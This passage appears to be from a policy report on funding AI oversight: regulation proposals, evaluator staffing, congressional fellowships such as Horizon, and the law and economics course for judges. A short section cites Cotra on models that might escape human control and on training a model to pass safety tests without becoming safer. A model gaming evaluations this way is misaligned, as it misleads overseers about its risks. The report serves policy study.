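- The government could block a release, or even a company's internal use or training of a model, after a defined administrative process.

The other two principles would moderate progress across the industry and slow the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Amodei argued that voluntary commitments aren't enough because a single company that abandons them could put the public at risk.

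In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race that Amodei wanted to slow. This is a stronger reason to scrutinise who would write the tests and grant the licences than to reject outside testing, which would bind Anthropic too.

The proposal's prospects depend on a divided government. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. One academic Stanton interviewed expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation, while another thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Because a fellowship takes a year to plan and another to run, planning can't wait until the question of regulation is settled, but training hundreds of people for licences that may never exist would be unwise.

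Even if the law passed, embedded evaluation alone would employ few people. If all six companies in the White House accord hosted a team the size of METR's, they would need 36 evaluators, less than 2% of the people expected to finish technical AI safety fellowships in 2026. Teams ten times as large would employ 360. Bioethicists could work in thousands of hospitals and well over a hundred medical schools, but only a few companies build frontier models.

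Those figures exclude the people who would design tests, staff a licensing agency and write the companies' own risk assessments. The total could also be much larger if lawmakers extended the rules to banks, hospitals and others that use frontier models, as well as the companies that build them. A funder should estimate demand from the number of organisations a rule would cover and the number of qualified people each would have to employ.

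Philanthropy can pay for some of this work before any law provides for it. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Adjusted for inflation, that is probably comparable to everything philanthropists spent on founding bioethics. At a guessed cost of $500,000 a year per evaluator, including computing and overheads, the money would support about 47 evaluators for three years.

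Government bodies may find it harder to offer competitive pay. Anthropic pays even its fellows, who are there to learn, at a rate of about $200,000 a year. Inspectors need to understand the same models, and the best of them could earn more by joining the companies they inspect. A funder could top up salaries for a while, but an inspectorate would be in a weak position if it relied on donations to keep its staff.

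### The missing vacancy and the missing textbook

The success of bioethics may be harder to repeat in AI because AI companies, unlike American medicine, haven't left oversight to others. They employ safety researchers, write their own risk reports and decide which outsiders to admit. This makes them more like the European medical societies than the American one.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing AI because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an advanced model might try to escape human control. A company can train a model to do well on a safety test without making it safer, and companies' public claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. For now, Cotra thinks outside evaluators should act more like scientists, producing new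 evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

If Cotra is right, the best thing a funder can buy is a tested set of methods, like Beauchamp and Childress's textbook, that regulators could adopt when they need one. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But an early method could stay in use too long. Doctors were still learning the textbook's four principles decades later, which did little harm because the principles are broad. A particular test for deception in AI models might be obsolete within a year, so a law should name the risk to be tested and leave the choice of test to a body that can revise it.

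### Too many researchers?

Some people in AI safety complain that the field's programmes train too many researchers and too few people for policy, operations and management. The biggest fellowships do concentrate on research, and employers in the MATS interviews already had more junior researchers than they could supervise. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away about $14 million per employee in 2025, which suggests funding has grown faster than the number of people able to manage it.

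In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research by how much each would reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million could buy over two years. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. They also report a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills and recommend targeted training programmes.

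This is limited evidence against the complaint. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, several of the top scores came from three or four raters each, and the survey left out policy and governance. The shortage of researchers was one of the report's reasons for doing the survey, not one of its findings. The ratings do suggest that evaluation is a good subject for technical fellows. A field can also have too many researchers overall and still lack people who can test for a specific danger.

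A count of fellows by profession can't settle the matter either. In 2025 the field's policy, governance and advocacy workforce was only about a sixth smaller than its technical one. Not every job needs its own fellowship. An experienced finance director can learn enough about AI safety in a few months to run an organisation, but would need much longer to learn to design experiments on language models. It can therefore make sense to train researchers and recruit managers from elsewhere, provided AI safety organisations are willing to hire from outside their usual networks.

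Data on vacancies and staffing would be better evidence. If management posts stay open longer than research posts at similar pay, or if researchers often end up managing budgets and hiring, the complaint is probably right. Funders could collect this information from the organisations they already support.

Amodei's proposal would also change the mix of skills that oversight needs. An agency that blocks a model needs researchers to interpret the tests, but it also needs lawyers to defend the decision in court, investigators to interview staff, and managers who can finish a review before the model is out of date. Bank supervisors, software auditors and laboratory inspectors already do parts of this work. A funder could offer them six months of training in AI while their employers hold their posts open, as universities did for many Rockefeller fellows. They could then return to their jobs if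 Congress passed no such law.

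## Placing fellows in government

A law on frontier AI would create work for inspectors, but its drafters also need help from someone who understands AI. A placement can supply that person quickly because the office already exists and an outside organisation pays the salary. Congress has good reason to accept, since House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to Brookings Institution figures cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO sees the value of free expert help but thinks Congress gives too little attention to what the fellows' sponsors want.

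### How a placement works

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, a notice to students, gives the Horizon Institute for Public Service's timetable for its 2027 fellows in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies:

1. Applicants answer written questions by the end of August 2026. Horizon interviews candidates, checks references, sets a short paid work test and makes most offers by the end of November.
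2. From January to March, fellows train part-time and online while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.
3. In April and May, fellows approach the offices they want to work for. Horizon introduces them and helps with applications and interviews, but each office decides whom to take. Nearly every fellow finds a host, and most get several offers.
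4. Fellows usually start in the summer, for six months if they are junior and a year otherwise, and some stay for a second term. Horizon pays them, and the host directs and supervises their work.

A fellow therefore depends on Horizon for this year's salary and often on the host for next year's job. That gives fellows a strong reason to do what the host wants, even if the donors would prefer something else.

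The legal basis for a placement depends on where the fellow works. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 covers federal agencies. Its definition of an agency includes only a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, and not the offices of senators and representatives, although press coverage of Horizon cites the act for Congress too. Each chamber has its own rules for those offices.

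In 1977 the House banned private money for official work, and its ethics committee soon decided that the ban covered free labour too. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members can choose their fellows, but the committee explained in a 1990 letter that they can't raise money for the programmes that supply them. A programme meant to relieve the government's shortage of experts fits the exception a little awkwardly, because the fellow is supposed to gain more than the office does. The manual describes a fellow as someone in mid-career whose usual employer keeps paying them, though one of its examples approves a visitor who lives on a programme's stipend.

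The Senate requires more paperwork. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Senate Code of Official Conduct*, anyone who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year without being a government employee must agree in writing to follow the code. The fellow's supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much.

The agency, the fellow and the fellow's employer make a written agreement. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from OPM, the federal personnel office, an assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more, and the agency can pay all, some or none of the cost. Two conditions are awkward for a programme like Horizon's. The sending organisation must already have employed the person for at least 90 days in a career position, so a fellow whose salary starts on the first day in the agency would need another legal route. OPM also tells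 agencies not to offer these people permanent appointments or use the scheme to help anyone change careers, which is what Horizon hopes its fellows will do. Former fellows can presumably still apply for government jobs. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that OPM lacks complete and accurate data on the scheme, so it would be hard to find out how often agencies ignore the guidance.

Federal law normally forbids outsiders to top up an official's salary. But the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 specifically allows an organisation to pay an employee it sends to work in government, according to *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), a memo from the head of the Office of Government Ethics. The criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies.

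| | House office | Senate office | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the fellow must avoid | Duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly | Issues related to the interests of the company or industry that pays | Decisions that directly and predictably affect the employer's finances, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| Public record of who pays | None required | Reports at the start, every quarter and at the end | The agreement records it, but agencies need not send a copy to OPM |
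| Who enforces the rules | Mainly the member, since the House can't enforce its rules against non-employees | The senator's office and the ethics committee | The agency and the courts |

The rule for agencies is about money, so a foundation with strong opinions on AI but no financial stake in it could pay for a fellow who writes AI policy without breaking the rule. Congress refers more loosely to "interests" and "benefit", and much of the argument over Horizon is about whether a policy goal counts as either.

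### The science society fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has brought scientists into Congress as fellows since 1973. It now works with more than 30 partner organisations, most of which have a much narrower focus than AAAS. Each partner selects and pays its own fellow, and AAAS provides an orientation and helps the fellow find an office. AAAS's incomplete alumni directory lists 230 placements in the Senate and 106 in the House between 2008 and 2018, or roughly 30 a year.

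With so many sponsors, no one sponsor can decide what kind of scientist Congress hears from. But each is close to its own fellow, and some sponsors lobby. The American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 to work for the Senate energy committee in 2016. The fellow worked on a large energy bill that would have allowed private companies to test experimental reactors at government laboratories. The society had lobbied for the nuclear provisions and endorsed the bill. POGO did not accuse the society of planning this, and the public record doesn't show which parts of the bill the fellow handled. The society described its relationship with fellows in Congress as "arms-length", but the arrangement still looks very much like what the Senate rule forbids.

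POGO had found similar cases two years earlier, in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. For almost four years, IEEE-USA, which represents engineers, paid one fellow $120,000 a year to work for Senator Harry Reid, and the fellow became Reid's adviser on energy and transport. The contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory had kept at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. Alexander later chaired the subcommittee that sets the laboratory's budget. A former fellow from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that the laboratory gained an employee who could "translate the political landscape into opportunities for the lab". Sandia's spokesman said that its fellows never work on issues that affect the laboratories.

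Disclosure was poor too. Of the AAAS fellows listed in the Senate between 2008 and 2018, only 30% had filed both required forms. The figure was 50% in 2017–18, after POGO's first investigation. Some fellows named AAAS as their sponsor instead of the society that paid them. POGO first reported that 27% of the older forms omitted the source of the fellow's pay, but later put this at about 16%. Someone who relied on the Senate's records would miss many fellows.

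Sponsors also define success differently. The nuclear society's fellow stayed on as committee staff, which Horizon would count as a good result. The Society for Research in Child Development advertised that about half its fellows began or returned to academic careers, where they could teach students how science and policy interact. A low share of alumni in government might therefore mean that a programme failed, or that it sent people back to universities as planned.

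### Horizon's record

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea for the fellowship while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. Few programmes would train them. Open Philanthropy, which was also CSET's main funder, incubated the fellowship and set aside $2.9 million for its first fellows in 2022. Horizon then became a separate organisation and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

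Horizon has grown quickly since. Its 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, its largest up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. In a job notice on Mediabistro, Horizon says that by early 2026 it had placed more than 100 people through the fellowship and helped over 1,000 through events, advice and headhunting. It credits this wider work with "many dozens" of job moves, a much vaguer claim than the count of fellows. In 2026 Horizon also began an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk says is meant to place experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security.

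Pay has risen as well, as the 2026 terms in PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* and the other two notices show:

| | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | – |
| 2026 cohort | $75,000 | $113,000 | – |
| 2027 cohort | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |

Fellows also get money for health insurance or other benefits, and for professional development. In 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the programme attracted people who wouldn't later work for a government salary. The new senior rate will test that concern, because someone who has led a team for years may not apply for less, but may also face a pay cut if they stay in government.

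Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. That is high, even for people selected because they wanted such careers. But the figure includes jobs outside government, and some of the think tanks that hire in this area rely on the same donor as Horizon. It also doesn't show how long people stayed. A funder who wants to strengthen government itself would learn more from the number of alumni on a public payroll after two or three years.

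Horizon has placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, as well as the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). Its think-tank hosts include the conservative Heritage Foundation. These placements make it hard to call Horizon partisan, but they don't address the main complaint against it, because people in both parties can share a donor's view of AI.

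### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies that build advanced AI, and of three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. The network's funder, Open Philanthropy, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put great weight on the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

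Some critics thought these fellows would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, worried that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Zwetsloot also told the Chronicle that one fellow had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and another had helped run the government's free COVID test programme. Because Zwetsloot chose these examples, a list of what every fellow worked on would be better evidence, and Horizon could compile one if hosts agreed.

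The claim about screening is too generous to the first cohort. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider applicants who, like the funder, were interested in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and asked for no particular worldview. People can be interested in catastrophic risks without expecting a catastrophe, but someone who studied biased hiring software might reasonably have decided not to apply. That wording was gone from Horizon's website by the time Politico looked, so the claim may well be fair for later cohorts.

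Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were its consultants. Horizon also denied steering fellows to particular offices, and the matching process supports this. An AI specialist would naturally want to work for a senator who was writing an AI bill, and that senator would want an AI specialist, so the pattern Politico found could have arisen without a plan. Some of Politico's examples were also weaker than others. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. But a donor can still influence policy without choosing the offices, by paying for one kind of expert whom offices can then take on for free.

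The most serious charge came from POGO's Tim Stretton, who thought it was a conflict of interest for fellows to draft legislation or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He described AI as "inserting its staffers into Congress" (Politico added the word "industry" in brackets). The backers did have financial links to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, whose survey of earlier fields Open Philanthropy published, sat on Anthropic's board, and Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

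None of this makes Horizon an arm of the industry. The money for OpenAI was a grant, not an investment, Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from the Anthropic shares. It was also unclear whether regulation would benefit the companies. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller rivals, while Raji and Venkatasubramanian expected licences to protect the few companies that could afford to comply. A rule with a high enough threshold could burden the leading companies at first, then protect them once smaller rivals grew enough to be covered. OpenAI's chief executive had asked for licensing, but one of Anthropic's co-founders had publicly opposed it.

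The charge is stronger if it is about policy goals instead of profit. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and it paid for people who helped write AI policy. Stretton would object to that even if nobody owned shares. Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that AAAS and TechCongress, which also funds technologists in Congress, do much the same, but POGO had criticised AAAS's partners too. POGO also pays fellows on House committees. It publishes their stipends, bars them from work that would benefit POGO and limits its contact with them to matters such as pay. POGO therefore meets its own standard, though a watchdog can probably find useful work outside its agenda for a fellow more easily than an AI funder can for an AI specialist.

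The Washington Examiner wrote about a different policy, export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. It found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mentioned such controls. One had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, so the fellow didn't bring the subject to the agency. The article also reported that Senator Jim Banks, after hosting a Horizon fellow, had introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. Banks's office didn't answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security hawks want the same controls for their own reasons, so the timing is weak evidence of the fellow's influence. The article repeated Stretton's 2023 remarks, so both articles contain the same criticism from POGO.

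David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money. Horizon lists its fellows online and Politico had little trouble tracing the grants, so "hide" is too strong, but Skaggs was right about the official record. In the Senate, a form that names Horizon but not its donors satisfies the rule, and the House requires no form. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Examiner reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year.

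### What would answer the critics, and at what cost

| | AAAS partner societies | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | More than 30 partners, each paying its own fellows | Several donors, with one couple providing most of the early money |
| Who selects the fellow | The society that pays | Horizon, not its donors |
| Policy positions | Some societies lobby on their fellows' subjects | Horizon takes none, but its largest known donor has strong views |
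| Disclosure | Senate forms, which many fellows don't file | Fellows listed online, but Senate forms need not name donors |

The societies have many sponsors, each very close to its own fellow. Horizon keeps donors further from individual fellows, but its fellows depend largely on one source of money. A better programme would combine the societies' range of sponsors with Horizon's independent selection.

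The easiest improvement is fuller disclosure. Horizon could publish each fellow's host, stipend and dates, as POGO does, along with every large donor and its share of the budget. Some donors would dislike this. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy individuals, has given Horizon millions of dollars, and the people behind those gifts may prefer to stay anonymous. Disclosure would not remove the conflict of interest, but it would let a senator decide whether to accept it.

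Limiting any one donor's share would curb donor influence more but sacrifice far more funding. If no donor could provide more than a quarter of Horizon's income, it would need $35.4 million from others before it could accept $11.8 million from Good Ventures. In practice it would have to turn most of the Good Ventures money away and train fewer people. Horizon already refuses donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. That loses much less funding, but somebody has to judge each donor's motives.

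Recusal addresses the conflict most directly, but if fellows avoided every subject their donors cared about, Horizon's AI fellows could hardly work on AI. A narrower rule might bar them from working on bills that a major donor has lobbied for and grants that would go to a donor's other beneficiaries. Such a rule is much more practical when no donor dominates, because a fellow whose salary comes from twenty sources can avoid one donor's bill and still have plenty of other work.

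The government could also pay for fellows. A 2027 fellow costs Horizon about $150,000 a year in salary and standard stipends, and agencies can already agree to cover some or all of the cost of an assignment. An agency that pays half shows that it doesn't want the fellow only because the fellow is free. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, so that fellowships like Horizon's were "no longer necessary". For congressional offices, that would require members to vote for larger staff budgets, and free fellows make it easier to put off that vote.

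## Teaching judges and professors: the law and economics programme

A placement brings a new expert into a government office, usually for a year. Funders can also teach the officials who already work there, which requires no new post and no agreement about who will pay the salary later. The best-studied example is an economics course, usually two weeks long, that almost half of America's federal judges took between 1976 and 1999. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) estimates how the course changed their rulings. The course grew out of a campaign to bring law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse law, into American law schools.

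In law and economics, an owner is careless not to build a $1,000 fence that would remove a 1% chance of a $200,000 injury. The expected loss without the fence is $2,000, so the owner would not be careless if it cost $3,000. The same reasoning applies to punishment. If a firm saves $10,000 by dumping waste and inspectors catch one dumper in five, a fine below $50,000 won't deter it. Before economists took up the subject in the late 1960s, lawyers mostly justified criminal penalties as retribution or as a way to reform the criminal.

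### From Chicago to the summer school

Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. According to Muehlhauser, the economist Friedrich Hayek arranged for the Volker Fund, a private foundation, to pay to bring Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to Chicago. Henry Manne took a law degree there in 1952 and later did more than anyone else to spread the subject.

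Manne's first attempt failed, as Gindis and Medema (2022) recount in *One Man a Committee Does Not Make*. In 1965 he persuaded the national associations of economists and law schools to set up a joint committee. It was supposed to help the two professions learn from each other, but Manne drafted a lopsided first report, in which he wrote that law professors needed to correct their economics, while economists mainly needed to pay more attention to legal topics. The committee proposed paying economists to write critiques of the legal literature, starting with criminal law, products liability and antitrust (the law on monopolies and mergers). Its members disagreed about what the subject should be, and one of them, the economist George Stigler, had doubted from the start that a formal committee would help. Manne gradually withdrew, nobody equally zealous took over, and the committee lasted more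 than a decade without directly influencing the field. A plan for a law school centred on economics at the University of Rochester also failed.

In 1971 Manne started a summer school in economics for law professors. He no longer needed a committee to agree on what to teach, and professors who disliked the idea could stay away. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999) reports that more than a thousand professors eventually completed these two-week programmes. Henry Butler directed Manne's centre for a time and was a close friend of Manne, so his praise needs some discounting, though he is frank enough to mention that he once resigned from the centre in anger.

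Manne's timing was good because many people wanted more social science in legal education, and a rival movement that applied sociology to law had failed to establish itself in law schools. *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* (Gindis and Medema, 2026) concludes that he could not have succeeded without these conditions. Bioethicists had similarly benefited when American doctors left medical ethics to others.

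There was also plenty of easy research to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that a major law review might accept an article four days after he had the idea for it. A law professor who already knew bankruptcy law could write something new after learning that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year. So two weeks of teaching was enough to start people on research, which is unusual. A machine learning researcher might also get started on AI safety that quickly, but a lawyer probably couldn't.

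### Fellows and famous schools

Manne also ran the Olin fellowships, which paid for people trained in economics to take law degrees. Sixteen of the 33 fellows became academics, mostly in law schools. That is a high share for law graduates, who usually take better-paid work, but some of them would surely have become academics anyway. The fellowships did remove one obstacle, since someone who already has an economics degree may be reluctant to pay for three more years of study.

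The John M. Olin Foundation, which sponsored the fellowships, had learned about law and economics from Manne and became the field's largest funder. In the early 1980s it began paying for programmes, and sometimes centres, at the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto followed between 1986 and 1989.

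Law schools compete for the same professors and students, so a school that doesn't teach a subject offered at Harvard and Yale can look out of date. Famous schools also train many of other schools' professors, who take the subject with them. Approval from famous schools makes it safer for a junior professor elsewhere to take up the subject, since a tenure committee can hardly dismiss it as eccentric. A funder who begins with less prestigious schools gets none of these advantages, even if those schools are more welcoming.

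Prestige may not fully explain why the later schools adopted law and economics, because Olin paid them too. A historian could separate the two causes by looking for schools that started teaching the subject in the late 1980s without a grant. If there were many, much of the spread came from imitation.

The cost was low in either case. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics between 1985 and 1989. Even if all of it had gone to the eleven schools named above, each would have received about $400,000 on average. By comparison, the Whitaker Foundation gave Boston University alone $14 million for biomedical engineering. Law professors don't need laboratories, and the schools already employed people who could teach the courses after some retraining.

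Manne took a different route at George Mason University, where he became dean in 1986. Farrell (2009), in *Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics*, describes the result as an explicitly libertarian law school. A dean can keep a school closer to its donors' purpose by choosing staff who agree with each other, but he cannot make scholars at Yale take their views seriously. Olin gained influence at the elite schools but had less control there. According to the law blog post *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*, moderate liberals, rather than the free marketeers Olin preferred, increasingly dominated the subject as it entered the mainstream.

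### Two weeks with the judges

Manne did not know a single federal judge when he invited all of them to Key Largo, Florida, in November 1976. His centre paid the whole cost of attending, and judges could bring their families. He hoped for 25 judges and got 19. The next class had more applicants than places, and demand stayed high until the late 1980s.

Manne believed that nobody could learn economics in two or three days, and that such a short course might do more harm than good. The first course lasted two and a half weeks, and later ones usually lasted two. Instructors sat at different tables during meals to steer conversation towards economics, and a remote location kept judges away from their courthouses. Judges and teachers called each other by their first names, and in the evenings they argued about the limits of economics and whether the course was brainwashing.

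The centre ran 24 of these courses between 1976 and 1998. By 1990, about 40% of sitting federal judges had taken one. Applications then fell, perhaps because younger judges had working spouses and couldn't be away for two weeks, or because they had already learned some economics in law school. If the second explanation is right, Manne's courses for professors had reduced demand for the judges' course. The centre cut the course to ten days in 1998. The Law & Economics Center's *Short Course on Economics for Judges* describes a later version that lasted three days, the length Manne had warned against.

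Companies helped pay for the programme. According to the October 2024 manuscript of the judges study (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), Manne recalled sending eleven major corporations a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust and getting $10,000 from each. In January 1980 the Washington Post reported that the centre had 105 corporate contributors, and that they almost always had a case before some federal judge.

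That year, a judicial ethics committee decided that a free seminar was a gift, which judges could accept if they disclosed its value and everyone got the same terms. Judges were not to attend if the sponsor was likely to be involved in litigation on a related subject. Manne agreed to pay the direct costs of the judges' course only with money from foundations unconnected to companies, and to spend corporate gifts on overheads and other courses. Companies no longer paid for judges' hotel rooms, but their gifts towards overheads left the centre with more money for the judges' course, so the separation was partly a matter of bookkeeping.

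### How to measure the effect of a course

Ash and colleagues compared each judge's record before and after the course with the records of judges who attended in other years. They left judges who never attended out of their main analysis. Judges who like free markets may be keener to study economics, so simply comparing those who attended with those who didn't would be misleading.

Suppose Judge A attends in 1978 and Judge B, in the same court, attends in 1984. Between 1977 and 1980, the share of Judge A's votes that go against regulators rises from 40% to 55%, while Judge B's share rises from 42% to 45%. Judge B's three-point rise indicates how much the law and the cases had changed for everyone, so the estimated effect of the course is the other 12 points. The study did this for all the judges at once, with a model that amounts to:

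*Outcome = judge's usual tendency + average for that court and year + effect of having attended + chance*

Comparing judges within the same court and year is fair because American federal courts mostly assign cases to judges at random. Without random assignment, a judge might seem to have changed after the training only because colleagues had started sending them different cases.

The main risk of bias is that judges chose when to attend. A judge who was already turning against regulation in 1978 might have signed up that year, and the change would be credited to the course. First-come admission makes this less likely. Manne's staff could not pick judges who seemed open to persuasion, and late applicants to a full class had to wait for a later one, so the year a judge attended depended partly on how quickly the judge applied. The appointing president's party did not predict the year of attendance,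 although older judges tended to go earlier.

Admission by application date is still not random, because a judge with a sudden enthusiasm for economics may apply sooner. The safeguard also disappeared in the late 1980s, when the course stopped filling up. Ash and colleagues repeated their main analyses of appeal courts using only the years before 1987 and found similar or larger effects.

### What changed in court

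The study covered the circuit courts, which hear appeals in panels of three judges, and the district courts, which hold trials. To measure economic language, the researchers started with eleven terms, such as "transaction costs" and "externalities", and used software to estimate how close the wording of each opinion was to this vocabulary. These are the main estimates:

| Outcome | Change within about six years of attending | Change over all years |
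|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up 0.36 standard deviations | Up 0.03, close to nothing |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 percentage points | Up 17 points |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 points | Up 5 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Conservative votes in other cases | Up 6 points, not clearly different from zero | Up 3 points, not clearly different from zero |
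| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 points | – |
| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20% | – |

The result on agencies is the most important for policy. If a judge would otherwise have voted against an agency in 40 of 100 such cases, the course would raise that to 56. The 95% confidence interval for the short-run figure is wide, from about 3 to 29 points. Another reason for caution is that, in most versions of the analysis, judges were already moving against the agencies in the three years before they attended. When the researchers allowed each judge a separate trend over time, this pattern disappeared and the effect of the course remained, but they could not rule out that some judges enrolled because their views were changing.

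The 30-point figure for conservative votes is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a hand-coded sample of about 5% of cases. Ash and colleagues used the more cautious 5-point figure to estimate the course's wider influence. About 40% of circuit judges attended, so the average judge would have moved by 2 points, a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. But the data are also consistent with no effect on this measure, so "a tenth" is a rough guess.

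The sentencing result is the most surprising, because the course paid little attention to criminal law. Economic theory could support longer sentences, since a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of arrest, or equally fewer prison terms, since prisons are expensive and prisoners produce little. The increase was smaller for drug crimes, and Ash and colleagues suggest that this reflects teachers such as Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs. However, Butler reports that Friedman stopped teaching after a few years. The sentencing data start in 1992, so he probably never taught most of the judges behind this result.

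Earlier drafts made bigger claims:

| Earlier claim | Where it appeared | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language spread to colleagues who hadn't attended | 2017 and 2019 drafts | Little evidence of it in the 2024 manuscript |
| Other judges cited trained judges more often | 2017 draft | No increase in the 2024 manuscript |
| Attendance predicted racial and gender gaps in sentencing better than the appointing party did | 2017 draft | Absent from the published abstract |
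| Trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement | 2022 working paper | Mostly unclear results in the 2024 manuscript, with only about 100 cases in the main sample |

The first three claims were in a conference draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017). In March 2019, Ash et al. still reported the spread to untrained colleagues, and added that trained judges ruled against the tax authorities more often. The antitrust claim remained until Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022). The researchers deserve credit for dropping claims that didn't hold up, but a funder who read only the 2017 draft would expect far too much from a two-week course.

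Cao's study conflicts with one of the remaining results. It found that law school education predicted how much economic language district judges used, but training after their appointment did not. Ash and colleagues, by contrast, found that economic language increased in district court opinions after judges attended the course. Their result on language in the circuit courts also disappeared when they included judges who never attended in the comparison. This could be because economics was spreading through law schools and journals, so judges who never attended were also picking up its language. If so, the course may only have taught judges economics earlier than they would otherwise have learned it.

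Of 364 graduates on a 1998 list, 220 had also taken an advanced course in quantitative methods, and some went on to courses in subjects such as antitrust and corporate finance. The centre sent graduates reading material and invited them to events. The estimates for the first course include the effects of any follow-up it led to, so a funder who pays only for a two-week course should expect a smaller effect.

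### A method or a political outlook?

Manne insisted that the course taught economics as a science and left its legal implications to the judges. The list of lecturers partly supports this, since it included Paul Samuelson, the best-known liberal economist of the time, as well as Friedman. But George Priest, who taught on the programme, observed that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." He wrote in *Henry Manne and the Market Measure of Intellectual Influence* (1999) that Manne kept liberal economists to subjects they didn't know well.

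According to the agenda for the 1991 course, Armen Alchian, a free-market economist and the course's mainstay, taught five of the fourteen classes. Charles Goetz taught four, including those on monopoly, property rights, and law and economics. Samuelson taught two, on the mathematics of financial markets and on international trade, and Orley Ashenfelter taught two on statistics. Priest was wrong about Samuelson's familiarity with his topics, at least for that year, because Samuelson assigned his own writing on both. The division of topics still favoured the conservatives. Samuelson defended free trade, on which he agreed with them, and he taught no class on when governments should regulate.

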